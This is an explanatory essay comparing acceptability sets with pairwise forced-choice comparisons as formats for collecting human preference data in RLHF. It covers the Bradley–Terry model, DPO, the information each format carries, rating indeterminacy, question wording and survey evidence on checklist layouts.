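# Acceptability sets and pairwise comparisons as ways to collect human preferences for language models

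## How human judgments train language models, and the two formats compared

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, after which it tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including the harmful and useless parts. So they add another stage, in which people judge responses the model has written and a training algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of response they judged well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Coyne (2026) describes it in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* as the dominant method at present.

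The judgments come from annotators, who are often paid contractors. In the most common format, a forced-choice comparison, an annotator sees two responses to one request and must pick the better one. She cannot answer that both are fine or that both are useless. In the alternative format, she sees several responses together (a slate) and marks every one she finds acceptable. The marked responses form an acceptability set, which may be empty or contain the whole slate. Acceptability sets may give a more stable training signal, but much of the evidence on this comes from crowdsourcing, survey research, linguistics, and the checking of AI systems that grade other AI systems, rather than from model training.

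### From a prompt to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the process to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. The paper is old for this field, but Coyne's 2026 outline of the process has the same basic structure.

Training on human judgments begins with a prompt, the text that a user might type. OpenAI gathered about 33,000 prompts for this training, some from customers and some from its own contractors. The model then writes several responses to each prompt. These rarely match, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws from them at random. OpenAI had already trained its model on about 13,000 prompts, many with answers that contractors had written, so its responses were at least attempts at the task.

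About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Ranking several responses at once was a faster way to collect comparisons, but training still used pairs.

The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a second language model with a different last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of a next word. It scores responses in place of the annotators, who could never read all the text that the next step produces. Pairs from one slate overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a slate in the same training batch. The same precaution should matter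 for acceptability sets, which also yield several overlapping pairs from one judgment.

The last step is the policy update ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model under training). The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake, the model could drift into odd regions of language where the reward model's scores mean little. The quantity that the algorithm maximises therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

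$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $r$ is the response's score. $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers can then repeat the process with new judgments of the updated model's responses.

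### From choices to scores

The reward model has to produce scores, and annotators supply only choices. The bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modeling. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a score, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

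$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance.

Training then looks for scores under which the choices that annotators actually made were likely. Write $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one she rejected. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average over all pairs of

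$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores. If she chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every response's score changes nothing. This means that when scores come from comparisons alone, no particular score marks a response as good enough. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point afterwards by shifting the scores until the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

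*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the reward model's score for a response with $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a measure of how much more probable the response has become since training began. Standard DPO still uses pairs of responses, but it applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the method is much simpler to implement because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

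### One slate, three ways of judging it

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and the model has written four responses. Response A recommends ten minutes, then cold water to stop the cooking. Response B is just "About ten minutes." Response C is "It depends on the egg." Response D is "Three minutes", which would leave the yolk liquid. The table shows one annotator's judgments in each of the three formats.

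| Format | What she sees | What she returns | Pairs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice comparison | B and C | B | B over C |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | A, then B, then C, then D | Six: A over B, C and D; B over C and D; C over D |
| Acceptability set | A, B, C, D | A and B | Four: A over C and D; B over C and D |

The four pairs in the last row are discordant pairs, meaning that she accepted exactly one of the two responses. Her marks don't order A and B, or C and D, but unlike the ranking, they show which responses she found acceptable. A second annotator might rank the four responses identically but insist on the cold water. He would mark only A, and his set would yield three discordant pairs. The two annotators have the same ranking but different acceptance thresholds. An annotator's acceptance threshold is the level of quality above which they mark a response as acceptable.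 Someone who marks every response, or none, produces no discordant pairs.

Researchers choose whether to break a judgment into pairs. Rafailov and colleagues note that the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, can handle several ranked answers. Other loss functions can use the marks in an acceptability set one response at a time.

### Two tasks that share a name

People use "multi-label" for two different annotation tasks, and confusing them leads to bad inferences. An acceptability set contains the responses in a slate that an annotator marks as acceptable, while a response set contains every rating of a single item that she considers reasonable.

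Response sets come from work on the LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of human annotators. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) is about finding a sound way to check such judges against human raters. In the paper, a rater asked whether a text is toxic can answer Yes, No, or both. Answering both indicates rating indeterminacy, meaning that more than one rating of the item is reasonable.

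*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, considers whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch reader may hear a slur from the Second World War. Yes and No are both defensible, and asking more people will not make either answer wrong.

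The two kinds of set mean different things, though they look alike on paper. An annotator who marks both A and B in the egg slate thinks that both responses will do, and may have no doubt about it. An annotator who marks both Yes and No for the Cheesehead sentence has found that the question, as it stands, can be answered either way. The tasks can also be combined. If an annotator is asked whether response B is acceptable and may mark both Yes and No, the result is a response set about acceptability.

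"Forced choice" changes meaning in the same way. In the work on judges it usually means that a rater must pick one rating for one item, while in model training it means picking one of two responses. The 2025 framework covers comparisons, with Win, Tie and Lose as the options, but the rater still marks verdicts on a single pair. A result in favour of response sets is therefore primarily about rating questions, and applying it to slates and reward models requires a further argument.

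### Where the formats come from

Letting people mark more than one option is much older than language models. In 1953, Coombs proposed that people taking a multiple-choice test cross out every alternative they consider wrong, which would show partial knowledge that a single answer does not. Psychologists often call the format subset selection. Approval voting, which several authors set out in 1977 and 1978, lets voters approve as many candidates as they like without ranking them. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) trace both histories and adapt the idea to paid labelling work.

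In the earlier test format, people mark several answers when they are unsure which one is right. Voters who approve several candidates are instead saying that they would accept any of them, since an election has no right answer. Acceptability sets are closer to this kind of ballot. Response sets differ from both formats because they allow several ratings to be correct at once. The 2024 paper by Guerdan and colleagues already had a "valid response set", containing every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. The 2025 paper had raters mark the reasonable ratings themselves.

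Results about elections don't automatically apply to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter has a view on each. In RLHF, each annotator sees a tiny sample of the endless possible responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged.

Pairwise comparison became the default. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response and keeps ratings as supplementary data, though he calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". A common argument for collecting preferences is that judging is easier than writing, since people can tell which of two poems is better long before they could write the better one. This argument supports collecting judgments instead of handwritten answers, but it doesn't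 favor pairs, because marking the acceptable responses is also judging. The Bradley–Terry model probably did more to make pairs the default, because it was a ready-made way to turn choices into the single number that reinforcement learning needs. DPO later removed the reward model but kept the Bradley–Terry formula and the pairwise data format.

Other formats are also in daily use. Lambert's examples include thumbs up or down on a single response, comparisons that allow a tie, and image generators that let users pick from several pictures. Coyne lists the format of annotators' input among the basic design decisions in RLHF and notes that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all.

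### What a stable signal could mean

When Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "stable", they mean that the optimisation behaves well. Here, the stability of a training signal is a property of the human judgments and of what a model learns from them, and it has at least three possible meanings.

Test–retest agreement measures how often an annotator gives the same judgment when she sees the same item again some weeks later. She may not always do so. Lambert lists drift during and after labelling as one way real preferences depart from the theory behind a single reward score.

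Another test is whether annotators agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, whose judgments were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Whether a developer should want high agreement depends on the annotators' role. On Coyne's analysis, agreement is a suitable test when annotators apply the designers' standard or report on matters of fact. When they represent a population whose members want different things, the developer may need to record their disagreement.

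The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish annotators who waver from annotators who consistently disagree with each other. A 73% preference for A could come from a hundred annotators who each pick A about 73% of the time, or from 73 who always pick A and 27 who always pick B. Retesting the same people would reveal the difference, because only the first group would change their answers. With one judgment from each person, the pooled data look the same.

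The remaining sense is whether two reward models, trained on different samples of annotators or prompts, order the same responses in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time with three random seeds, and measured how well the models predicted choices in the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose judgments were in the training data. That is reassuring about new annotators, but two equally accurate models can still disagree. If each is right on 70% of pairs, their agreement can range from 40% of pairs, if their mistakes never overlap, to 100%, if they make the same mistakes.

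Annotators can also be consistent without producing useful training data. Two annotators who accept every response in every slate will agree completely with each other and with their own earlier judgments, but they will produce no discordant pairs (one response accepted, the other rejected) to train on. A fair comparison of the formats has to count usable pairs as well as measure consistency.

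## What each format reveals and what it hides

Suppose an annotator would rate the quality of four responses at 9, 7, 6.5 and 2, on a scale with no fixed top or bottom. Nobody sees these numbers, and she may not have them in mind herself, but they make it easy to check what a researcher could recover from her answers.

Suppose an annotator scores three responses 9, 7 and 6.5, and a fourth below 6. If her acceptance threshold is 6, her acceptability set holds the first three. A stricter colleague who gives the same scores but has a threshold of 8 accepts only the 9. Forced-choice comparisons would not distinguish the two annotators, because both would pick the higher-scored response in all six pairs.

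The two annotators would also give the same six answers if every response were bad. If each response scored four points lower, the slate would be 5, 3, 2.5 and −2. Both annotators would then mark nothing as acceptable, but their comparisons wouldn't change because the responses would still be in the same order.

Repeated pairwise comparisons can reveal the gaps between responses' scores, but not the scores themselves. Annotators don't always make the same choice, and under the Bradley–Terry model they are less consistent when the gap is small. If four responses to a prompt have scores of 9, 7, 6.5 and 2, annotators would pick the 9 over the 7 about 88% of the time, the 7 over the 6.5 about 62%, and the 6.5 over the 2 about 99%. With enough answers, a researcher can estimate the gaps from these percentages. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a researcher could add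 five points to every response to one prompt, subtract five from every response to another, and fit the comparisons equally well.

Acceptability sets carry information about how good the responses are, but only relative to the annotator's threshold. An annotator with a threshold of 2 would mark the 5, the 3 and the 2.5 in the weaker slate, which is the same pattern of marks that the first annotator gave the better slate. Three marks out of four could therefore come from a demanding annotator judging a decent slate or a lenient annotator judging a poor one.

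### How much one answer can carry

Information theory offers a rough way to compare the formats. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, and a question with $n$ equally likely answers yields $\log_2 n$ bits.

| Judgment | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One forced-choice comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
| Acceptability set for four responses | $2^4 = 16$ | 4 bits |
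| Full ranking of four responses, without ties | $4! = 24$ | about 4.6 bits |

The table slightly overstates the set's advantage, because the annotator reads four responses to mark a set and only two to make a comparison. But a set still records more information when she reads the same two responses. Forced choice gives her two possible answers (1 bit), while marking a set gives her four (2 bits), since she can accept the first, the second, both or neither.

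Someone could also collect all six comparisons from the slate of four. The answers can form 64 patterns (6 bits), but only 24 of them fit a ranking, so a consistent annotator conveys the same 4.6 bits as if she had ranked the slate. The other 40 patterns contain a circle, in which she prefers one response to another, that one to a third, and the third to the first. A circle is evidence that she is guessing or torn, which neither a ranking nor a set could reveal in this way.

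These figures are upper limits. An annotator who accepts nine responses in ten, each independently of the others, conveys about 0.47 bits with each mark and 1.9 bits with a set of four. Comparisons also convey less when the answer is obvious. Comparing the 9 with the 2 yields about a hundredth of a bit.

Bits also don't measure whether the information is the kind that a developer needs. To know our annotator's full order and threshold, a researcher would have to place the four responses and the threshold in a line. There are 120 ways to do that, which is 6.9 bits, so neither format provides enough information alone. Her ranking leaves five possible positions for the threshold, while her set of three leaves six possible orders, because the accepted responses could come in any order among themselves. The ranking's advantage in bits grows with larger slates. For nine responses, a set can carry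 9 bits and a ranking about 18.5.

### Which pairs a set puts in order

Training on pairs needs discordant pairs. If an annotator accepts $m$ of $k$ responses, each accepted response forms a discordant pair with each of the $k - m$ rejected ones, so the set orders

$$m(k-m)$$

pairs. For a slate of four, that is three pairs if she accepts one or three responses, four if she accepts two, and none if she accepts all or nothing. The most productive set is an even split. Even then it orders four of the six pairs in a slate of four, and 20 of the 36 pairs in a slate of nine.

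With a threshold of 6, our annotator ranks three responses above the 2, while her stricter colleague ranks the 9 above the other three. Both rank the 9 above the 2, so pooling their sets orders five of the six pairs. Only the 7 and the 6.5 remain unordered, and ordering them would take an annotator whose threshold falls between them.

An acceptability set records a difference between two responses only when the annotator's threshold falls between them. A wide gap is more likely to contain the threshold, so on average over many annotators, sets favour clear differences. But one annotator's set can omit a clear difference and include a close call, so it isn't a reliable filter for noise. At a threshold of 6, the set doesn't rank the 9 above the 6.5, even though they are 2.5 points apart. At a threshold of 6.8, it ranks the 7 above the 6.5, and a pairwise loss would treat that half-point difference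 exactly like the seven points between the 9 and the 2.

A slate with no marks still reveals that the model failed on this prompt. Forced choice would have produced six winners from the same four failures. (Some comparison tasks also recover this information by adding answers such as "both good" and "both bad".)

### When a rater must pick one of two reasonable ratings

Forced choice loses information in a similar way when people rate one item at a time. Guerdan and colleagues formally model this case in their 2025 work on checking LLM judges. Their model covers response sets, which hold ratings of a single item, rather than slates of responses.

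Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic. Each rater holds one of three response sets: only Yes, only No, or both. Write $\theta$ for the shares of raters who hold each set, and $O$ for the shares who answer Yes and No when they may give only one answer. Raters who hold a single rating give that rating. Raters who hold both have to settle on one somehow, and $f$ is the probability that they settle on Yes. Then

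$$
\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{Yes}} \\ O_{\text{No}} \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{only Yes}} \\ \theta_{\text{only No}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}
$$

or $O = F\theta$ for short. $F$ is the selection matrix. It has a column for every possible response set and a row for every answer on offer, and each entry is the probability that a rater with that set gives that answer.

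The approval share of Yes, $\theta_{\text{only Yes}} + \theta_{\text{both}}$, is the proportion of raters who consider Yes reasonable, whether or not they also consider No reasonable. In a forced choice, all the raters who accept only Yes choose it, but only a fraction $f$ of those who accept both do.

People also make mistakes, so the full model has another matrix. A rater's stable response set contains the ratings that she would consistently endorse if she did the task carefully. The set she actually reports may differ, because she overlooked a reading of the comment or misread the instructions. The error matrix $E$ holds the probabilities of reporting each set given each stable set. With $\theta^*$ for the distribution of stable sets, the model becomes

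$$O = F E\, \theta^*$$

Suppose that, on careful reading, 80% of raters would accept both Yes and No as answers to whether a comment is toxic, and 20% would accept only No. If a quarter of the raters who would accept both miss the toxic reading, they report only No, and the measured approval share of Yes falls from 80% to 60%. So asking for response sets means raters no longer have to choose between acceptable ratings, but they can still make errors. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, even frequent errors had a limited effect on the estimated share of positive items if they did not favour either rating. Errors that favoured one rating had a much larger effect.

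### Two populations with the same forced choices

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even with no rater error, a researcher who has only forced choices can work out $\theta$ if and only if the task is fully specified. A fully specified task offers a separate answer for every response set a rater could hold. A plain Yes/No question offers two answers for three possible sets, so its forced choices are not enough to work out $\theta$.

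Two imaginary populations show why. In the divided population, 40% of raters accept only Yes and 60% accept only No. In the tolerant population, 20% accept only No and 80% accept both, flipping a coin when they must choose.

| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Yes under forced choice | Approval share of Yes | Approval share of No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
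| Tolerant population | 0% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Forced choice returns 40% Yes in both populations. Suppose a website removes a comment when at least half of its raters think that calling it toxic is reasonable. It should remove the comment if its raters are like the tolerant population, and keep it if they are like the divided one. If it relied on the forced-choice figures, it would keep the comment in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues report experiments in which this kind of confusion led to a poor choice of LLM judge.

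Hiring more raters would not help, because they would only measure the 40% more precisely. Replacing ten people in the tolerant population who hold both ratings with five who hold only Yes and five who hold only No leaves the expected number of Yes answers unchanged. Repeating this swap until nobody holds both ratings turns the tolerant population into the divided one. Every population along the way also gives 40% Yes, so infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same data.

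The proof expresses this swap in linear algebra. The "both" column of $F$ is a mixture of the other two columns, $f$ parts "only Yes" to $1-f$ parts "only No", so there are three unknowns but only two independent equations. Knowing $f$ doesn't solve this, since $f$ was known in the example and the two populations still looked alike.

Adding a Maybe option fixes this if raters are told to select it whenever Yes and No are both reasonable. $F$ then becomes a three-by-three matrix in which each response set leads to its own answer, so $O$ and $\theta$ are the same. This works well for a Yes/No question but not for longer scales. A five-point scale has 31 possible non-empty response sets, which is too many options to choose from. Letting raters tick every point they find reasonable collects the same information.

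Existing forced-choice data still limit what the approval share can be. If raters pick only ratings they consider reasonable, the approval share of Yes is at least the 40% who picked it. It could be as high as 100% if everyone who picked No also found Yes reasonable. If raters who find both reasonable choose by coin flip, the upper limit falls to 80%. An earlier framework by Guerdan and colleagues (2024) uses this kind of partial knowledge to put intervals around a language model's measured performance instead of giving a single figure.

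A small extra study can narrow the range further. The missing quantity is the probability that a rater who picked No would also accept Yes, which the 2025 paper calls $\beta$. Then

$$\text{approval share of Yes} = O_{\text{Yes}} + \beta\, O_{\text{No}}$$

In the divided population, $\beta$ is 0, so the formula gives 40%. In the tolerant population, two-thirds of the raters who picked No would accept both ratings, so $\beta$ is ⅔ and the formula gives 40% + ⅔ × 60% = 80%. A researcher can estimate $\beta$ by collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small part of the data, then use that estimate for the rest.

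### If raters resolve the choice differently

That last step depends on how alike the raters are. The model assumes that raters with the same stable set for an item are equally likely to make each error, and that raters who report the same set choose from it with the same probabilities. Under these assumptions, a cautious moderator and a free-speech enthusiast who both find Yes and No reasonable are equally likely to answer Yes. Real raters probably violate these assumptions, as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge they may.

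For one item and one fixed pool of raters, the equation holds even if the raters' habits differ, because $F$ contains the pool's average habits. Problems arise when a researcher compares two pools or applies one pool's $\beta$ to the other.

Suppose two groups of raters have the same views on whether a comment is toxic. In each group, 20% accept only Yes, 20% accept only No and 60% accept both. In one group, those who accept both flip a coin, so 50% of the group answers Yes. In the other, they give the comment the benefit of the doubt and always answer No, so 20% of the group answers Yes. With one answer per rater, a researcher would see a 30-point disagreement about toxicity, even though the groups differ only in how they break ties. With response sets, Yes would have an approval share of 80% in both groups.

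Correcting the forced choices would not fully fix this. Among the coin-flippers, 60% of those who answered No also accept Yes, so $\beta$ is 0.6. Applying that value to the other group gives 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%, which is 12 points too low. The correction needs data from raters in every group whose habits might differ.

When raters' habits differ, one direction of the theorem holds up better than the other. Forced choices on an underspecified task remain just as ambiguous, because the differing habits add unknowns. The other direction, that a Maybe option recovers everything, depends on raters using the option as instructed. The selection problem returns if a rater selects Maybe when she is merely unsure, or avoids it because it feels like a cop-out.

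When asked to mark every acceptable answer, a hurried rater may tick the first reasonable one he notices and move on. If one group has more hurried raters than another, it will look less tolerant than it is, and researchers can't tell from the acceptability sets alone whether its members have narrower views or were just in a rush.

### From ratings back to slates

An annotator may accept only response A, only response B, both or neither, but a forced choice allows only two answers. If 60% of annotators pick A, it may be because 60% accept only A and 40% accept only B, which gives A an approval share of 60%. But the share would be 100% if everyone accepted both and 60% liked A better, and 0% if everyone rejected both and 60% found A less bad. A single Tie option would not separate these cases either, because it records the same answer for annotators who like both responses and annotators who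 dislike both.

One part of the argument carries over less well. When a rater finds Yes and No equally reasonable, her forced answer is close to a coin flip, and the model can treat it as a nuisance. But an annotator who accepts both A and B may still think A is clearly better. Her forced choice hides her approval of B, but it records a real preference that her acceptability set would omit. That preference may be what the developer is paying to collect for model training.

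The main argument against acceptability sets is that they hide differences in quality among accepted responses. With a threshold of 6, our annotator gives the 9 and the 6.5 the same mark, so training on her marks alone would reward an adequate answer as much as an excellent one. More information is lost as the model improves. If a better model writes responses worth 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 8, she accepts all four and the slate yields no pairs, while a ranking would put all six pairs in order. Differences among rejected responses are hidden too. If she leaves both a clumsy refusal and a set of dangerous instructions unmarked, her set doesn't show which one she considers worse.

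Neither an acceptability set nor a single pairwise comparison records how much better one response is than another. A comparison gives the same result whether a person would rate the two responses 9 and 2 or 7 and 6.5. Researchers can infer the size of the difference only by pooling many comparisons and assuming, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that people choose less consistently when two responses are closer in quality.

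Response sets also don't record why a rater chose both Yes and No. The 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues distinguishes ambiguous tasks, in which the instruction gives too little context to infer what a speaker meant, from vague ones, which rest on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". More context might settle the first kind and a sharper definition the second, but the response set doesn't show which the rater needs.

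Pooling sets from several annotators can restore some of the lost order. Suppose four annotators agree that the responses in the original slate are worth 9, 7, 6.5 and 2, but have thresholds of 5, 6, 6.8 and 8. All four accept the 9, three accept the 7, two accept the 6.5 and nobody accepts the 2. The approval shares of 100%, 75%, 50% and 0% put the slate in the right order, although no annotator ranked anything. The gaps between the shares are unreliable because they depend on the annotators' thresholds. In this example, the 9 and the 7 are as far apart in approval as the 7 and the 6.5.

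If all four annotators instead had a threshold of 6, they would agree perfectly. The approval shares would be 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, which no longer rank the best three responses. Instructions that bring everyone to the same threshold would therefore make the marks more consistent but remove the differences between annotators that had put the good responses in order.

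## Writing the question and laying out the task

Whether annotators should share a threshold depends on whose standard the developer wants them to apply, and the question "Is this response acceptable?" doesn't specify whose. If a response contains a mild joke about a politician, an annotator may like the joke, expect most users to dislike it, and know that the developer's policy forbids it. She could honestly mark the response acceptable or unacceptable, depending on which standard she applies.

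### Acceptable to whom

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, they apply the designers' standard to cases that the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, they tell the designers something new, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority model, their judgments carry weight because they are a representative sample of the public and the designers have given them part of the decision.

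The wording of a question pushes annotators towards one of these roles. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" for authority. The table adapts this idea to acceptability sets.

| Question | What a mark is evidence of | What disagreement between annotators suggests |
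|---|---|---|
| Does this response follow the policy below? | How the designers would judge it | Someone misread the policy, or the policy has a gap |
| Would most users accept this response? | What annotators believe about users | Someone is wrong about other people |
| Would you accept this response if you had made this request? | The annotator's own standard | People want different things |

Asking annotators about their own standards works as a poll of users if the annotators resemble those users. Their answers carry authority only if the developer also agrees to be at least partly bound by them.

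Asking annotators whether most users would accept a response produces different numbers from asking whether they would accept it themselves. Suppose 60% of users would accept a response and every annotator knows this. If the annotators resemble the users and answer for themselves, about 60% will approve. If they answer for most users, all of them will. For a response that 40% of users would accept, the approval shares would be about 40% and zero. The majority wording hides minority views and removes the differences in approval share that can help rank good responses.

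If the instructions leave the standard open, each annotator has to pick one. Coyne calls this fragmentation. His example is the InstructGPT instructions, which told contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose view of those qualities counted. He suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. This is plausible, but he has no experimental evidence for it, and he calls for research on how instructions affect annotators. A developer can check for the problem by asking annotators to give a one-line reason for each of a sample of their marks. If some annotators cite the policy and others cite their own taste, the question needs rewriting.

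Different aspects of a response can be held to different standards. Coyne would treat a medication dose as a matter of fact, leave tone largely to the designers, and consult the community about offensiveness. A developer who wants judgments on all three from one slate should ask a separate question about each, because a single mark can't show which standard a response failed.

The question also has to convey how good a response must be to count as acceptable. "Acceptable" may be a low bar for a fluent language model, and annotators may accept everything. The average approval share will then be near 100%, with hardly any discordant pairs. Asking about a consequence, such as whether the annotator could use the response as it stands, should help. Including an obviously bad response, such as one that says to boil an egg for three minutes to get a firm yolk, should help too. Annotators who accept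 it are careless or very lenient (payment rules can discourage carelessness). If they reject it and accept everything else, the model may be good at these prompts, in which case the developer needs harder ones or an extra question about which response is best.

### A checklist or a separate answer for each response

Annotators can either tick the responses they accept or mark every response "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Survey researchers have found that people usually select more options when they have to answer yes or no to each. (These researchers call the yes/no layout "forced choice", which here doesn't mean picking the better of two responses.) Their respondents were answering questions about their own lives and opinions, so applying the results to people who judge model responses is an inference.

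Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn published the first experiment comparing yes/no questions with checklists in 1994, using a paper questionnaire and 2,210 high school students. On three questions, students marked an average of 3.03 options with the yes/no layout and 2.86 with a checklist, 2.47 and 1.53, and 1.18 and 0.96. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) report those averages in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* and add 16 comparisons. They surveyed Washington State University students twice on the web and once on paper, and received about 4,300 completed questionnaires. Students marked an average of 5.0 options per question with yes/no and 4.1 with a checklist. The yes/no average was higher in all 16 comparisons, significantly so in 15.

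The likely reason is that a checklist lets people stop early. Respondents who spent longer than average on a checklist marked 5.6 options, while quicker respondents marked 3.7. On eight of the ten questions that Smyth and colleagues tried in both orders, the quicker respondents were also significantly more likely to tick an option in the first three places than in the last three. Slower respondents showed that pattern on only one question.

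In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) of the Pew Research Center randomly assigned 4,581 American adults to a checklist or a series of yes/no questions about twelve unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure. More people reported each experience when asked yes/no questions, by eight percentage points on average, but the rank order of the experiences hardly changed. Answers to vaguer questions may depend more on layout. In an earlier Pew experiment, 78% of people answered yes when asked if "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, but only 44% ticked it on a checklist. Judging whether a response is acceptable seems more like answering that question than recalling a foreclosure.

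Lau and Kennedy argue that the higher figures are more accurate, because few people would falsely claim to have had treatment for addiction. That argument doesn't apply to acceptability judgments, because accepting a response isn't embarrassing. An annotator who accepts more responses in the yes/no format might just be agreeable.

There is also evidence against a large gap. Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, asked 201 American adults to select websites from short lists. Respondents selected 54% of the websites whether they used a checklist or a grid of yes/no questions. In a second survey of 260 people, the figure was higher with separate yes/no questions (58.5% against 55.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. Respondents much preferred the checklist, by 72% to 13% in the first survey.

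Lewis and Sauro point out that the largest gaps in earlier work came from separate yes/no questions, not grids. But they understate some of the other gaps. For the Washington State surveys, they divide the average number of marks on one question by the number of options across all the questions, which makes the gap less than one percentage point. Dividing by the number of options on a typical question makes it about seven. A follow-up by Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same...*, used a yes/no grid on the web and still found 4.72 marks against 4.17. A simpler explanation for Lewis and Sauro's null result is that their lists had only four or six familiar names, so people had little reason to stop early. A slate of four model responses is just as short but takes far longer to read.

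*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence from annotation. In the study, 917 annotators labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Those who could tick both labels on one screen found offensive language 51.6% of the time, against 54.4% to 59.0% for those who answered about each label separately. They also found the least hate speech. The researchers then trained a small language model on each group's labels. The model trained on the one-screen group's labels was the worst at predicting offensive language, but not hate speech. Its balanced accuracy on offensive language (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The study can't show how people mark several responses, because its annotators applied two labels to each tweet.

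A missed tick does more harm in model training than in a survey. Suppose the egg slate lists response B ("About ten minutes") first, and the annotator ticks it and moves on. She would have accepted A too, and prefers it, but her set now yields the training pair B over A. As Smyth and colleagues point out, a blank on a checklist can mean that the option doesn't apply, that the person is undecided, or that she overlooked it. A pairwise loss would treat every blank as a rejection, which is a good reason to require an answer for each response, even if annotators would rather have a checklist. In the web surveys, yes/no questions took two and a half times as long as checklists on average, but an annotator spends most of her time reading, so the proportional increase should be smaller for her.

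Smyth and colleagues recommend naming both answers in the question, as in "Is this response acceptable or not acceptable?", so that people aren't encouraged to mark only the yeses. To test whether people were saying yes to be agreeable, they also added a neutral or "don't know" answer to two questions. The added option drew no answers away from yes, and on one question it drew them mostly from no. Without a "can't judge" button, then, some annotators may reject responses they have no view on.

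### Size, order and company

Larger slates can yield more pairs, but they also give annotators more to read and more chances to stop early. Nobody seems to have measured the best size for acceptability sets. Four responses is a sensible start, since that is the smallest number OpenAI's contractors ranked at a time. A developer can try more if annotators still give the later responses in a slate as much attention as the first.

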